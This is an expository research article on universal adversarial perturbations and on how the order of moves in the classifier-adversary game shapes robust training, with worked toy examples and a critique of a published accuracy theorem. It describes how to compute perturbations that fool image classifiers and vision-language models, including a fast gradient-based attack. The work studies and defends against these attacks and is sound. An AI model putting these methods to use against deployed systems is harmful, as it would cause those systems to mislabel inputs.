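# Sequential and simultaneous games in universal adversarial training, and which order yields robust classifiers

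## Universal perturbations and the players' order of moves

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change that makes a classifier err on most of the inputs to which an attacker adds it. Universal adversarial training trains a classifier to withstand such changes by searching for weights that keep its loss low under the most damaging universal perturbation. Researchers often describe this problem as a game between the classifier and an adversary, but they disagree on the order of play. In some versions the classifier commits first and the adversary responds, in others both choose at once, and in a few the adversary commits first. The order can change the lowest error the classifier can achieve, whether the game has a stable solution, and which training algorithm suits it.

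A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "dog" to a photograph. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, written w. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, ℓ(w, x, y), which is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label y of an input x. Training uses the loss instead of the error rate because the loss varies smoothly with the weights, so a computer can use its gradient to reduce it.

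Most research on adversarial attacks concerns per-instance perturbations, for which the attacker solves a new optimisation problem for every image. For a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one vector d and adds it to every image. In both cases a radius, epsilon (ε), limits the size of the change in some norm, most commonly the maximum norm. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 10 in that norm means that no pixel value changes by more than 10.

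### The discovery

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such vectors exist for the leading image classifiers of the time. Their algorithm starts from a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's predicted label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would push that image across the network's decision boundary and adds it to the perturbation. If the perturbation then exceeds the radius, the algorithm projects it back. It makes several passes through the set, until the perturbation changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

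They computed perturbations from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used. They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label the perturbation changes.

| Network | Fooling rate, maximum norm, radius 10 | Fooling rate, Euclidean norm, radius 2000 |
|---|---|---|
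| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The perturbations are nearly invisible, because their Euclidean length of 2000 is only about 4% of the length of a typical image. Their direction matters a great deal, since random vectors of the same length fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the effect to the shape of the decision boundary. For many images, they computed the shortest vector that crosses the boundary, and found that these vectors lie largely in a subspace of far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random vector drawn from the 100 leading directions of that subspace fooled the network on 38% of new images. This structure may also explain why the attack needs so little data. A perturbation computed from 500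 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

The fooling rate differs slightly from an error rate because a changed label may correct a mistake, so Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) reported accuracy instead in *Universal Adversarial Training*. A ResNet-152 on ImageNet had a clean accuracy, measured on unchanged inputs, of 76.8%. Their faster, gradient-based attack reduced accuracy to 16.4%. This lower figure is universal accuracy, measured under a universal perturbation that the attacker computes against the finished model.

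Universal perturbations suit attackers who cannot see an input in advance or have no time to compute on it. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) gives the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which in effect adds one fixed pattern to every picture. Newer models have the same weakness. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents single perturbations that deceive many versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, as well as larger vision-language models that rely on it. *LAMP* (2026) applies the attack to language models that read several images at once. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) tests a defence on seven networks against five kinds of universal attack.

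### The game

The party that trains the model chooses the weights w, and the game literature simply calls this player "the classifier". The adversary chooses a perturbation d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε. The payoff is the average loss over N training examples when every input carries the same perturbation:

L(w, d) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ + d, yᵢ)

The classifier minimizes L and the adversary maximizes the same L, so the game is zero-sum.

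A best response is a player's optimal choice given the other player's choice. The adversary's best response to fixed weights is the perturbation with the highest average loss. The classifier's best response to a fixed perturbation is the set of weights that performs best on inputs shifted by that one vector. Finding these weights may be a much easier task.

In the classifier-first game the classifier commits to weights, and the adversary inspects them and responds. The classifier therefore judges each w by the worst perturbation that could follow it, and solves the min-max problem:

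min_w max_d L(w, d)

Economists call this a Stackelberg game with the classifier as leader. In the adversary-first game the adversary commits to a perturbation and the classifier trains with full knowledge of it, which gives the max-min problem:

max_d min_w L(w, d)

In both formulas, the player who commits first performs the outer operation. In the simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. A pair (w*, d*) is an equilibrium of this game if L(w*, d) ≤ L(w*, d*) ≤ L(w, d*) for every permitted w and d. Such a pair is also called a saddle point.

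A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as a single network or a single perturbation. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, from which the player draws at random. A small example makes the difference plain. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, give a two-by-two game which, with 1 added to every entry and its free parameter set to one half, looks like this:

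| Loss | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the classifier moves first, the adversary plays perturbation A against classifier 1 and perturbation B against classifier 2, so the loss is 1 either way. If the adversary moves first, it does best with perturbation B, to which the best response is classifier 1, and the loss is 1/2. The duality gap, which is the difference between these min-max and max-min values, is therefore 1/2. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell one player could do better by switching. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, the classifier plays classifier 1 with probability 2/3, the adversary plays perturbation A with probability 1/3, and the expected loss is 2/3.

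A classical theorem makes the two values equal, so that the order of moves does not matter, when L is convex in w and concave in d and the sets of choices are convex and bounded. The loss of a neural network does not have this convex-concave shape. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, therefore insist that adversarial training in its standard form is a sequential game, although much of the work on it uses solution concepts from simultaneous games.

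### Three meanings of "order"

The order in which the players commit determines what each player knows when choosing, and whether the problem is min-max, max-min or simultaneous.

The training program sets the order of updates. It usually cannot solve the inner problem exactly, so it takes small gradient steps on the weights w and the perturbation d. With alternating updates, it computes the step on d from the updated weights, whereas with simultaneous updates it computes both steps from the old values.

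In an evaluation, an attacker may compute the test perturbation after the developer has fixed the model, or reuse one made earlier for a different model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves the term "adaptive attack" for attacks constructed with knowledge of the completed defence, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very little use. An early experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shows why the timing matters. They computed a pool of ten perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network further on images that carried them. A new perturbation computed against the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before, and a second round of the same treatment left the rate at 80.0%. Training on a fixed pool gave the network only modest protection against a perturbation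 from outside that pool.

These matters can vary independently:

- Commitment and updates: Shafahi and colleagues use both alternating and simultaneous updates to attack the same min-max problem.
- Commitment and testing: Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe training as a simultaneous game, but measure accuracy under a perturbation computed after the classifier's latest update.
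- Updates and testing: Shafahi and colleagues compute the test attack against the finished network, whichever update rule produced it.

Readers can't tell from the formula or the loop in the code alone whether researchers had a sequential or a simultaneous game in mind. Pérolat and colleagues study a simultaneous game, but they write its aim as a min-max problem, and their algorithm computes the players' responses in turn. The algorithm is a version of fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past choices.

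### Two meanings of "universal"

"Universal" normally means that one perturbation is used for all inputs, but some papers use the word for an attack meant to work on all classifiers. In Gao and colleagues' "universal adversary game", the adversary commits first and may alter each training example differently. The attack is universal only because the same set of altered examples has to work against every network of a given structure, and by the more common definition it is a per-instance attack.

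A single perturbation can work across both images and networks to some degree. The vector that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of images, and they called such perturbations "doubly universal". Transfer was weaker from GoogLeNet, whose perturbation fooled the others on 39% to 46% of images. Huang and colleagues optimise one perturbation against a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders to make it transfer between models. These results cover only the networks tested, while an attack on all classifiers in the game-theoretic sense has to account for every classifier the other player could choose.

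### Universal attacks as a special case of per-instance attacks

A per-instance attacker chooses a function d(x), which may give a different perturbation for each input as long as every one stays within the radius. Nothing prevents the attacker from choosing the same vector every time. Every universal attack is therefore also a permitted per-instance attack, and the best per-instance attack must do at least as much damage as the best universal one. Mummadi and colleagues state this as a chain of inequalities, which holds for any weights whenever the attacker is also free to do nothing:

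clean loss ≤ worst universal loss ≤ worst per-instance loss

A classifier that withstands all per-instance attacks at a given radius also withstands all universal attacks at that radius, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a classifier labels points on a line as positive or negative according to their sign, the data are the two points +0.5 and −0.5, and the radius is 1. A single shift can move one point across zero, but it moves the other farther from zero, so a universal attacker causes at most 50% error. A per-instance attacker can shift each point in a different direction and cause 100% error.

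Real networks show the same gap. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, Shafahi and colleagues trained a network against universal perturbations of radius 8. It kept 91.8% accuracy under a universal attack but only 17.2% under projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong per-instance attack that takes repeated gradient steps. A network trained against PGD scored 86.1% and 45.8% on the same two attacks, so which network is more robust depends on the attack. Mummadi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation from their work on street scenes. A per-instance perturbation can weaken the edges of objects in the picture, but a universal attacker doesn't know where those edges will be and has to add misleading patterns instead. A network trained against added patterns may therefore remain vulnerable to perturbations that weaken real ones.

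The guarantee also requires both attacks to have the same radius, and in practice they often don't. Shafahi and colleagues note that on ImageNet a per-instance attack of radius 2 often seriously damages an ordinary classifier, while universal attacks typically use radius 10. Robustness to per-instance attacks at radius 2 does not guarantee robustness to a universal perturbation five times as large. Pérolat and colleagues found that standard per-instance adversarial training gave no protection on CIFAR-10 against universal perturbations of radius 16, which they attributed to the size of the perturbations.

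The inequality compares the worst attack of each kind, so it may not hold for the particular attacks an experimenter runs. Shafahi and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained against a single-step, per-instance attack. Its accuracy was 95.2% under that attack and 51.0% under a universal one. Those two results make the universal attack look stronger, but the network's accuracy fell to zero under PGD, which is also a per-instance attack.

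## How much error each order of moves allows

A player who moves second knows what the opponent has chosen, and that knowledge can only help. The classifier's loss is therefore lowest when the adversary commits first and highest when the classifier commits first, with the simultaneous game in between:

max_d min_w L(w, d) ≤ V ≤ min_w max_d L(w, d)

V is the mixed value, the expected loss when both players draw their choices from their mixed equilibrium strategies. On the left and right sides, the player who moves first commits to one definite choice.

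Gao and colleagues proved the inequality for per-instance attacks on a finite set of examples. Their introduction lists the three games in a different order, but the proposition and its proof give the order used here. The proof requires only that a mixed equilibrium exists, so it also covers universal perturbations. Suppose that at equilibrium the classifier's weights follow a distribution μ and the adversary's perturbation follows a distribution ν.

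For the right-hand inequality, let w′ be the weights that solve the min-max problem. The most damaging perturbation costs w′ exactly the min-max value, so a random draw from ν costs at most that much on average. At equilibrium, however, no weights can have an expected loss below V against ν. Writing E for an average over random draws:

min_w max_d L(w, d) = max_d L(w′, d) ≥ E_{d∼ν} L(w′, d) ≥ V

For the left-hand inequality, let d′ be the perturbation that solves the max-min problem. Against μ, no single perturbation can push the expected loss above V, and an average over weights is never below the minimum over weights:

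V ≥ E_{w∼μ} L(w, d′) ≥ min_w L(w, d′) = max_d min_w L(w, d)

Both inequalities can be strict. The two-by-two game of the previous section belongs to a family with a parameter a between 0 and 1, in which classifier 1 has losses 1 and 1 − a and classifier 2 has losses 0 and 1. The min-max value is 1, the mixed value is 1/(1 + a) and the max-min value is 1 − a, so the duality gap is a. Mixing lowers the classifier's loss by almost the whole gap when a is small and by about half the gap when a is close to 1.

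*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) states a similar chain of inequalities for per-instance attacks, but its adversary may commit to a probability distribution and keep the actual draw secret. Such an adversary secures the mixed value even when moving first, so the left-hand inequality becomes an equality. The max-min value applies when the classifier is chosen with the perturbation itself known.

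### One shift for two points

A small case gives all three values exactly. A positive example lies at +1 on a line and a negative one at −1. The adversary adds one shift d, of size at most ε, to both. The classifier chooses a threshold t and labels points above t positive and all others negative. The payoff is the error rate on the two examples.

The shift moves the positive example to 1 + d and the negative one to −1 + d. The classifier labels both correctly exactly when

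t − 1 < d ≤ t + 1

Each threshold t therefore classifies both examples correctly for shifts within an interval of length 2 centred on t. The positive example always stays to the right of the negative one, so outside that interval the classifier gets exactly one example wrong, an error rate of 1/2.

At radius 0.9, the threshold t = 0 makes no errors under any permitted shift, so the min-max value is 0. Since an error rate can't be negative, the other two values are also 0 and the order of moves makes no difference.

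At radius 1.5, the permitted shifts cover a range of length 3, so no single threshold classifies both examples correctly under every shift. If the classifier commits first to a threshold of −0.5 or higher, the adversary plays d = −1.5 and moves the positive example to −0.5, where the classifier labels it negative. If the threshold is below −0.5, the adversary plays d = 1.5 and moves the negative example to 0.5, where the classifier labels it positive. Every threshold therefore has a worst-case error of 1/2.

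If the adversary commits first, the classifier sets its threshold t = d, halfway between the two shifted examples, and the error is 0.

Suppose both players choose at once, and the classifier plays t = 0.6 and t = −0.6 equally often. The threshold 0.6 is safe against shifts above −0.4 and up to 1.6, and the threshold −0.6 is safe against shifts above −1.6 and up to 0.4. Every shift available to the adversary falls in at least one of these ranges, so it defeats at most one threshold. The expected error is therefore at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

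Suppose also that the adversary plays d = 1.5 and d = −1.5 equally often. A threshold is safe against 1.5 only if 0.5 ≤ t < 2.5, and against −1.5 only if −2.5 ≤ t < −0.5. No threshold meets both conditions, so every threshold fails at least half the time and has an expected error of at least 1/4. Since the classifier can hold the error to 1/4, the mixed value is 1/4. The classifier could do as well with any pair t and −t where 0.5 < t ≤ 1.

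A more flexible classifier would do no better when it commits first, because any deterministic rule gives one label to the point 0. If that label is negative, the adversary plays the shift −1, which moves the positive example to 0. If it is positive, the adversary plays +1, which moves the negative example there. Either way, the error is at least 1/2.

A more flexible classifier doesn't lower the mixed value either, but the adversary has to change its strategy. Shifts of +1.5 and −1.5 put the examples at four different places, and a rule that labels −2.5 and 0.5 negative and −0.5 and 2.5 positive makes no mistakes. Shifts of +1 and −1 put examples of both classes at 0, so if the adversary plays these equally often, every rule has an expected error of at least 1/4.

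The advantage of mixing shrinks as the radius grows. Let k be the radius rounded down to a whole number, plus 1. The adversary can choose k shifts spaced 2 apart, so that any threshold is safe against at most one of them. The classifier can choose k thresholds whose safe ranges together cover every permitted shift. The mixed value is therefore ½(1 − 1/k), which rises towards 1/2.

The argument about the point 0 extends to any number of examples in any number of dimensions. If two examples with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, one shift moves the first to their midpoint and the opposite shift moves the second there. A deterministic classifier gives the midpoint a single label, so one of those shifts causes an error. If no such pair exists, the classifier can give each point the label of its nearest example, and no attack of radius ε will cause an error on the training set. When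 the classifier can be any function and the set of examples is finite, the order of moves therefore matters only if the radius is at least half the smallest distance between examples of different classes.

### Why separate perturbations close the gap

A per-instance adversary with radius 1.5 can move the positive example left by 1 and the negative example right by 1, so that both land on 0. The classifier must then give them the same label and gets exactly one wrong, even if it knows the attack in advance, so the adversary can commit first and still secure an error of 1/2. If the classifier commits first, it can limit the error to 1/2 by labelling everything positive. The min-max and max-min values are therefore both 1/2, and so is the mixed value, which lies between them.

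| Radius | Universal, classifier first | Universal, simultaneous with mixing | Universal, adversary first | Per-instance, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 9.5 | 1/2 | 9/20 | 0 | 1/2 |

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the same holds for per-instance attacks on two-class problems in general. The classifier may label any region of the input space positive and the rest negative. The adversary replaces each class's distribution with one it can reach by moving no point farther than ε, choosing the two replacements separately. The payoff is the error rate. They showed that in Euclidean space the min-max value equals the max-min value and both players have optimal choices, which together form a pure Nash equilibrium.

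They also gave a formula for the common value. Suppose the two classes are equally frequent. Pair off the positive examples with the negative ones so that as few pairs as possible are more than 2ε apart, and let D be the share of pairs that still are. The lowest achievable error is

½(1 − D)

The two-point example has only one pair, whose points are 2 apart. At radius 0.9, 2ε is 1.8, so D = 1 and the error is 0. At radius 1.5, 2ε is 3, so D = 0 and the error is 1/2, as in the table.

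The same formula holds whichever player commits first. An adversary who commits first can take every pair within 2ε and move both members to their midpoint. Any classifier then gets one member of each such pair wrong, so the error is at least ½(1 − D). Pydi and Jog used a theorem by Volker Strassen to show that a classifier that commits first can choose a decision region with a worst-case error of ½(1 − D). They extended the equality to other spaces in which every two points have a midpoint, although they did not always establish that an optimal decision region exists there.

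A universal adversary can't carry out the midpoint attack, because it moves both members of a pair by the same vector d and so can't make two different inputs identical. A classifier that knows d can subtract it from every input to recover the original. If it may use any rule, the value of the adversary-first game is therefore the lowest error the classifier could achieve on unchanged data. A network whose first layer computes Wx + b can cancel d by replacing the bias b with b − Wd, if the limits on its weights allow the change.

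When the classifier is chosen first, it can't be designed to subtract the adversary's shift, because that shift hasn't been chosen yet. In the two-point example, the point 0 could be a positive example shifted left or a negative one shifted right. A per-instance adversary can create both cases in the same attack. The order of moves matters for a universal adversary because it shifts every example by the same vector, so it can create only one case at a time and gains from the ambiguity only if the classifier is chosen before the shift.

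A per-instance adversary's set of choices is convex, so randomising adds nothing new. If it has two permitted ways of perturbing the distribution of a class, it may also apply one to half of the probability and the other to the remaining half, which Pydi and Jog count as a single choice. A universal adversary can get this effect only by randomising, because moving the data by +1.5 half the time and by −1.5 half the time is not a single shift.

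Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extended the equality to a wide range of surrogate losses, which training uses in place of the error rate. The loss must be non-negative and satisfy a mild continuity condition. It must also never rise as the classifier's score for the correct label rises, and must fall to 0 as that score goes to infinity. Under these conditions, neither player benefits from the order of moves, and any optimal attack is optimal against every classifier that minimises the worst-case loss. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest this as a reason why attacks computed for one network often succeed against another, though they leave open how to compute an optimal attack.

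They also take the equality as support for optimising the classifier and the perturbations together, instead of using standard adversarial training, which computes a fresh attack on the current classifier at every step. This argument doesn't carry over to universal perturbations. At radius 1.5 in the two-point example, the two sequential games have different values, so an algorithm can't solve one by solving the other.

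The equality theorems also depend on letting the classifier choose any rule. Meunier and colleagues describe a per-instance problem with a negative example at 0 and positive examples at −1 and +1, each half as frequent as the negative one. The adversary can move each example by up to 1, and the classifier has only two rules to choose from. One labels points below −1/2 positive, and the other labels points above 1/2 positive. If the classifier commits to either rule, the adversary can make it wrong on every input. If the classifier picks one at random, the error falls to 3/4, because the adversary has to guess whether to move the negative example left or right. If the adversary commits to a direction first, the classifier picks the rule that still labels the negative example correctly, and the error is 1/2.

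Adding a third rule, "label everything negative", would close this gap. That rule has an error of 1/2 under any attack, the value Pydi and Jog's formula gives for these data. The gap in Meunier and colleagues' example therefore comes from having only two classifiers to choose from, while the gap in the shift example persists even when every rule is available. Both causes can be present in universal training of a neural network, because the perturbation is shared across inputs and a network of fixed size can represent only some rules.

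### When a solution exists

A min-max problem may have no solution, since the worst-case loss might approach a lowest value without reaching it. Gao and colleagues rule this out for networks of fixed width and depth with a standard theorem that requires the payoff to be continuous and each player's set of choices to be compact (closed and bounded, for finite lists of numbers). They keep every weight between −E and E for some positive E, which makes the set of weights compact. A universal adversary chooses from the vectors with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, and this set is also compact.

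With universal perturbations, the classifier-first and adversary-first games both have solutions. The output of an ordinary network changes continuously with its weights and its input, so the average loss L(w, d) is continuous. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum, so the adversary has a best response to any fixed weights. If a small change in the weights alters the loss by at most some amount for every perturbation, it alters the worst-case loss by at most that amount. The worst-case loss is therefore continuous in the weights and reaches its minimum somewhere in the permitted box. The weights at that point solve the classifier-first game. The same argument with the players' roles exchanged shows that the adversary-first game has a solution.

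Some common losses need the limit on the weights to have a minimum. Once a network labels every training example correctly under attack, scaling up its scores lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so without a limit the loss can keep getting closer to 0 without reaching it. Frank and Niles-Weed address the same problem with the exponential loss e^(−α) by letting the classifier's score be infinite. The error rate is not continuous, but on N examples it can take only N + 1 values, so the maximum and the minimum always exist.

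These results show that a solution exists, but not how to find it. A neural network's worst-case loss can have many local minima, and computing that loss exactly would require solving the adversary's problem exactly.

Compactness and continuity do not guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium. The min-max and max-min values must also be equal, because each player's choice has to be optimal against the other's. The shift game at radius 1.5 has a solution whichever player commits first, but it has no pure equilibrium. When the error is 0, the adversary can switch to a shift that raises it to 1/2. When the error is 1/2, the classifier can return it to 0 by moving its threshold to t = d. Gao and colleagues show that the same compactness and continuity conditions do guarantee a mixed equilibrium in the simultaneous game.

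The convex-concave condition from the previous section would make the two values equal. Without it, the order of minimisation and maximisation is crucial, as Ma, Yao and colleagues stress in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023), a study of local versions of min-max solutions.

Even very simple classifiers fail to meet this condition. Suppose the classifier in the two-point example gives each point a score ax + b and labels it by the sign of the score. Its loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−α)), where α is the score for a positive example and minus the score for a negative one. This loss is convex in a and b, as the condition requires, but it is also convex in d, where the condition requires it to be concave.

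The gap also exists when we measure logistic loss instead of error rate. At radius 1.5, the best classifier chosen before d has b = 0 and a of about 0.8, with a worst-case loss of about 0.52. If the classifier is chosen after d, setting b = −ad cancels the shift, and raising a then makes the loss as small as the limits on a and b allow.

The mixed value, however, equals the min-max value, because an adversary who plays +1.5 and −1.5 equally often forces an expected loss of at least 0.52 for every choice of a and b. Randomising doesn't reduce this classifier's logistic loss, although it halved the threshold classifier's error rate. Conclusions about the order of moves can thus depend on whether the payoff is a loss or an error rate.

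### Lowest loss and highest accuracy

The classifier-first solution has, by definition, the lowest worst-case loss of any permitted network. Gao and colleagues claim that, for per-instance attacks, the solution under the Carlini–Wagner margin loss also has the highest adversarial accuracy of any network with the same structure. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner margin loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right label, so it is negative when the network is right and positive when it is wrong.

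The claim matters because it would connect the game that training is meant to solve with the measure that researchers report. Its proof compares the margin-loss game with a second game, in which the payoff is −1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A classifier that solves the second game has the highest adversarial accuracy. Gao and colleagues correctly show that, on each input, a perturbation that maximises the margin loss causes an error whenever any permitted perturbation would. They then conclude that the weights with the lowest average margin loss also have the lowest average payoff in the second game. This doesn't follow, because the average margin loss depends on the size of each margin, while accuracy depends only on its sign.

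Two classifiers and two inputs are enough to show the problem. Suppose the worst-case margin losses are as follows:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | −10 | +1 | −4.5 | 50% |
| Classifier B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 100% |

If classifiers A and B are the only choices, A solves the classifier-first game because it has the lower average loss. Yet A gets input 2 wrong under attack, while B gets both inputs right. A's very large margin on input 1 more than makes up for that mistake in the average.

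One might object that a real class of networks would contain something better than either. But the same failure occurs in the simplest possible network, one without hidden layers. Take two positive examples at x = 1 and one negative example at x = 0, and let a per-instance adversary move each by up to 0.1. The positive score minus the negative score is s(x) = ax + b, where limits on the weights keep a and b between −1 and 1. The average worst-case margin loss is

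−(2/3)a − (1/3)b + 0.1|a|

The average loss is lowest at a = 1 and b = 1, where it equals −0.9. The score there, x + 1, is positive for all three examples under any permitted attack, so the network mislabels the negative example and has an adversarial accuracy of 2/3. With a = 1 and b = −1/2, the average loss is higher, at −0.4, but the network labels all three examples correctly under every permitted attack. The accuracy theorem is therefore false as stated, at least for networks of this kind. The example doesn't show how often the problem affects deeper networks, which can more easily give large margins to both classes.

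There seems to be no published correction. Gao, Yu and Liu repeat the claim unchanged in the abstract of their 2023 workshop paper, *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning*.

The part of the proof about the adversary also fails for universal perturbations, because a universal adversary must trade inputs off against one another, whereas a per-instance adversary can maximise the loss on each input separately. Suppose one perturbation gives margin losses of +5 and −1 on two inputs, and another gives +1 and +1. The first has the higher average loss (2 compared with 1) but causes one error, while the second causes two. An attack that maximises the average margin loss can therefore overstate a network's universal accuracy.

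A bounded loss sometimes does better. For two-class problems with per-instance attacks, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that a function that minimises the worst-case value of one such loss also minimises the worst-case error. This loss is 1 when the network is wrong, falls linearly to 0 as the margin in favour of the right label grows to a chosen size ρ, and stays at 0 beyond that. The proof relies on the equality of the min-max and max-min values. The loss is never smaller than the error, but the two have the same value against the adversary's optimal distributions, so they must coincide at the solution.

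That proof allows the classifier to be any function. With ρ = 1, classifier A in the table has an average bounded loss of 1/2 and classifier B has 0, which is the right ranking. With ρ = 10, A still has 1/2, but B has 0.9 because its margins of 1 are small compared with ρ, so the ranking is wrong again. An unrestricted classifier could avoid this by multiplying all its scores by 10, but a network with limited weights might not be able to. The Carlini–Wagner loss does not meet Frank and Niles-Weed's conditions, because it has no lower bound and keeps decreasing as margins grow on inputs the network already labels correctly.

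*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) attributes several practical failures of adversarial training to replacing the error rate with a surrogate loss. Attacks that maximise a surrogate are known to overestimate robustness, and networks trained in the standard way often fail against stronger attacks.

The flaw also affects a result on the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues add a multiple of the ordinary loss on unchanged inputs to the adversarial loss. They prove that the new solution has an adversarial loss at least as high as the original solution's and an ordinary loss at least as low. Both results follow from the definitions of the two solutions and remain valid. But their claim that the new solution can't have a higher adversarial accuracy relies on the faulty theorem. In the three-example network, adding enough of the ordinary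 loss could in principle move the solution to a more accurate threshold.

The added loss would have to be a different kind of loss, because this network's margin loss on unchanged inputs is also lowest at a = 1 and b = 1. With enough weight, the bounded loss with ρ = 0.2 would move b to −0.2 and make the network correct under every permitted attack.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether clean accuracy could be raised without giving up robustness. They trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 with the margin loss, against per-instance attacks of radius 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They then trained the networks further on unchanged images, but let the weights change by no more than 3%. Clean accuracy rose from 45.7% to 46.8% for one network and from 72.2% to 75.4% for the other, while adversarial accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 29.0% and 40.1%. They explain that adversarial accuracy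 counts correct labels, and a small enough change in the weights usually leaves that count unchanged, so there is room to improve performance on clean images. This explanation doesn't depend on their description of the starting networks as having maximal adversarial accuracy, which neither the theorem nor the training establishes.

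## Training when the classifier commits first

Universal adversarial training (UAT) is an attempt to solve the classifier-first game for networks of realistic size. Shafahi and colleagues released the method in 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2020. They look for weights w that minimise the worst-case loss

φ(w) = max L(w, d) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where L is the average training loss defined in the first section. To lower φ by gradient descent, a training program needs a way to find the adversary's best response to the current weights, and it needs the slope of φ at those weights.

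### Finding a damaging perturbation

The original attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues solves a small optimisation problem for each image in turn. Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with stochastic gradient ascent. Their method draws a batch of images, adds the current perturbation to all of them, and computes the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the perturbation. It then moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, projects it back to the permitted radius, and continues with the next batch.

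The usual training loss, cross-entropy, causes a problem here. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation raises the loss on a single image to 1,000 and leaves it at 0.1 on 99 others, while a second perturbation raises the loss to 3 on 60 images and leaves it at 0.1 on 40. The first has an average loss of about 10.1 and the second only 1.84, although the second does far more harm. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss on each image at a constant β:

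min{ℓ(w, x + d, y), β}

With β = 9, the averages become 0.19 and 1.84, so the search selects the second perturbation. Once an image's loss passes β, its gradient is zero and the image no longer influences the search. In their tests on Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, the attack did more damage with β = 9 than without a cap. The cap makes the loss track the error rate more closely, but not exactly, because the attack can still increase its objective by raising the loss on misclassified images whose loss is below the cap.

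The attack's strength also depends on the type of gradient step. On a wide residual network with 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, an attack with plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6% at radius 8. Steps with momentum, Adam (which rescales each coordinate of the gradient) and signed steps (which use only the sign of each coordinate) each reduced it to between 13.1% and 13.8%.

The new attack is also much faster than the original. With the same 5,000 ImageNet images and ten passes through them, it reduced the validation accuracy of Inception-V1 to 19.8% in 482 seconds, while the original reduced it to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds. On VGG-16, the new attack reduced accuracy to 22.5% in 953 seconds, and the original reduced it to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds. This speed makes it practical to run the attack inside a training loop.

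### The slope of the worst-case loss

When the weights change, the adversary's best response changes too. One might therefore expect the slope of φ to include a term for the movement of the perturbation. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that no such term is needed. If the set of permitted perturbations is compact, L and its gradient in w are continuous, and the best response d* to w is unique, then

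∇φ(w) = ∇_w L(w, d*)

In words, the program can find the best response, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary gradient step on the weights.

The proof squeezes the change in φ between two quantities. Let h be a small change in the weights. The perturbation d* is still available to the adversary after the change, so

φ(w + h) − φ(w) ≥ L(w + h, d*) − L(w, d*)

Let d_h be the best response to the new weights w + h. It was already available before the change, so

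φ(w + h) − φ(w) ≤ L(w + h, d_h) − L(w, d_h)

Each right-hand side is a change in loss with the perturbation held fixed. As h shrinks, d_h approaches d*, because d* is the only best response to w. To first order, both bounds then equal the gradient at d* times h.

A gradient taken at a perturbation other than the best response can point the wrong way. For example, the linear classifier from the previous section scores a point x as ax + b, with examples at +1 and −1, logistic loss and a perturbation radius of 1.5. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the best response is the shift +1.5. The slope of the loss with respect to b is about +0.29 at that shift, so lowering b reduces the worst-case loss. At the shift −1.5 the slope is about −0.19, so a gradient step computed there would raise b and increase the worst-case loss.

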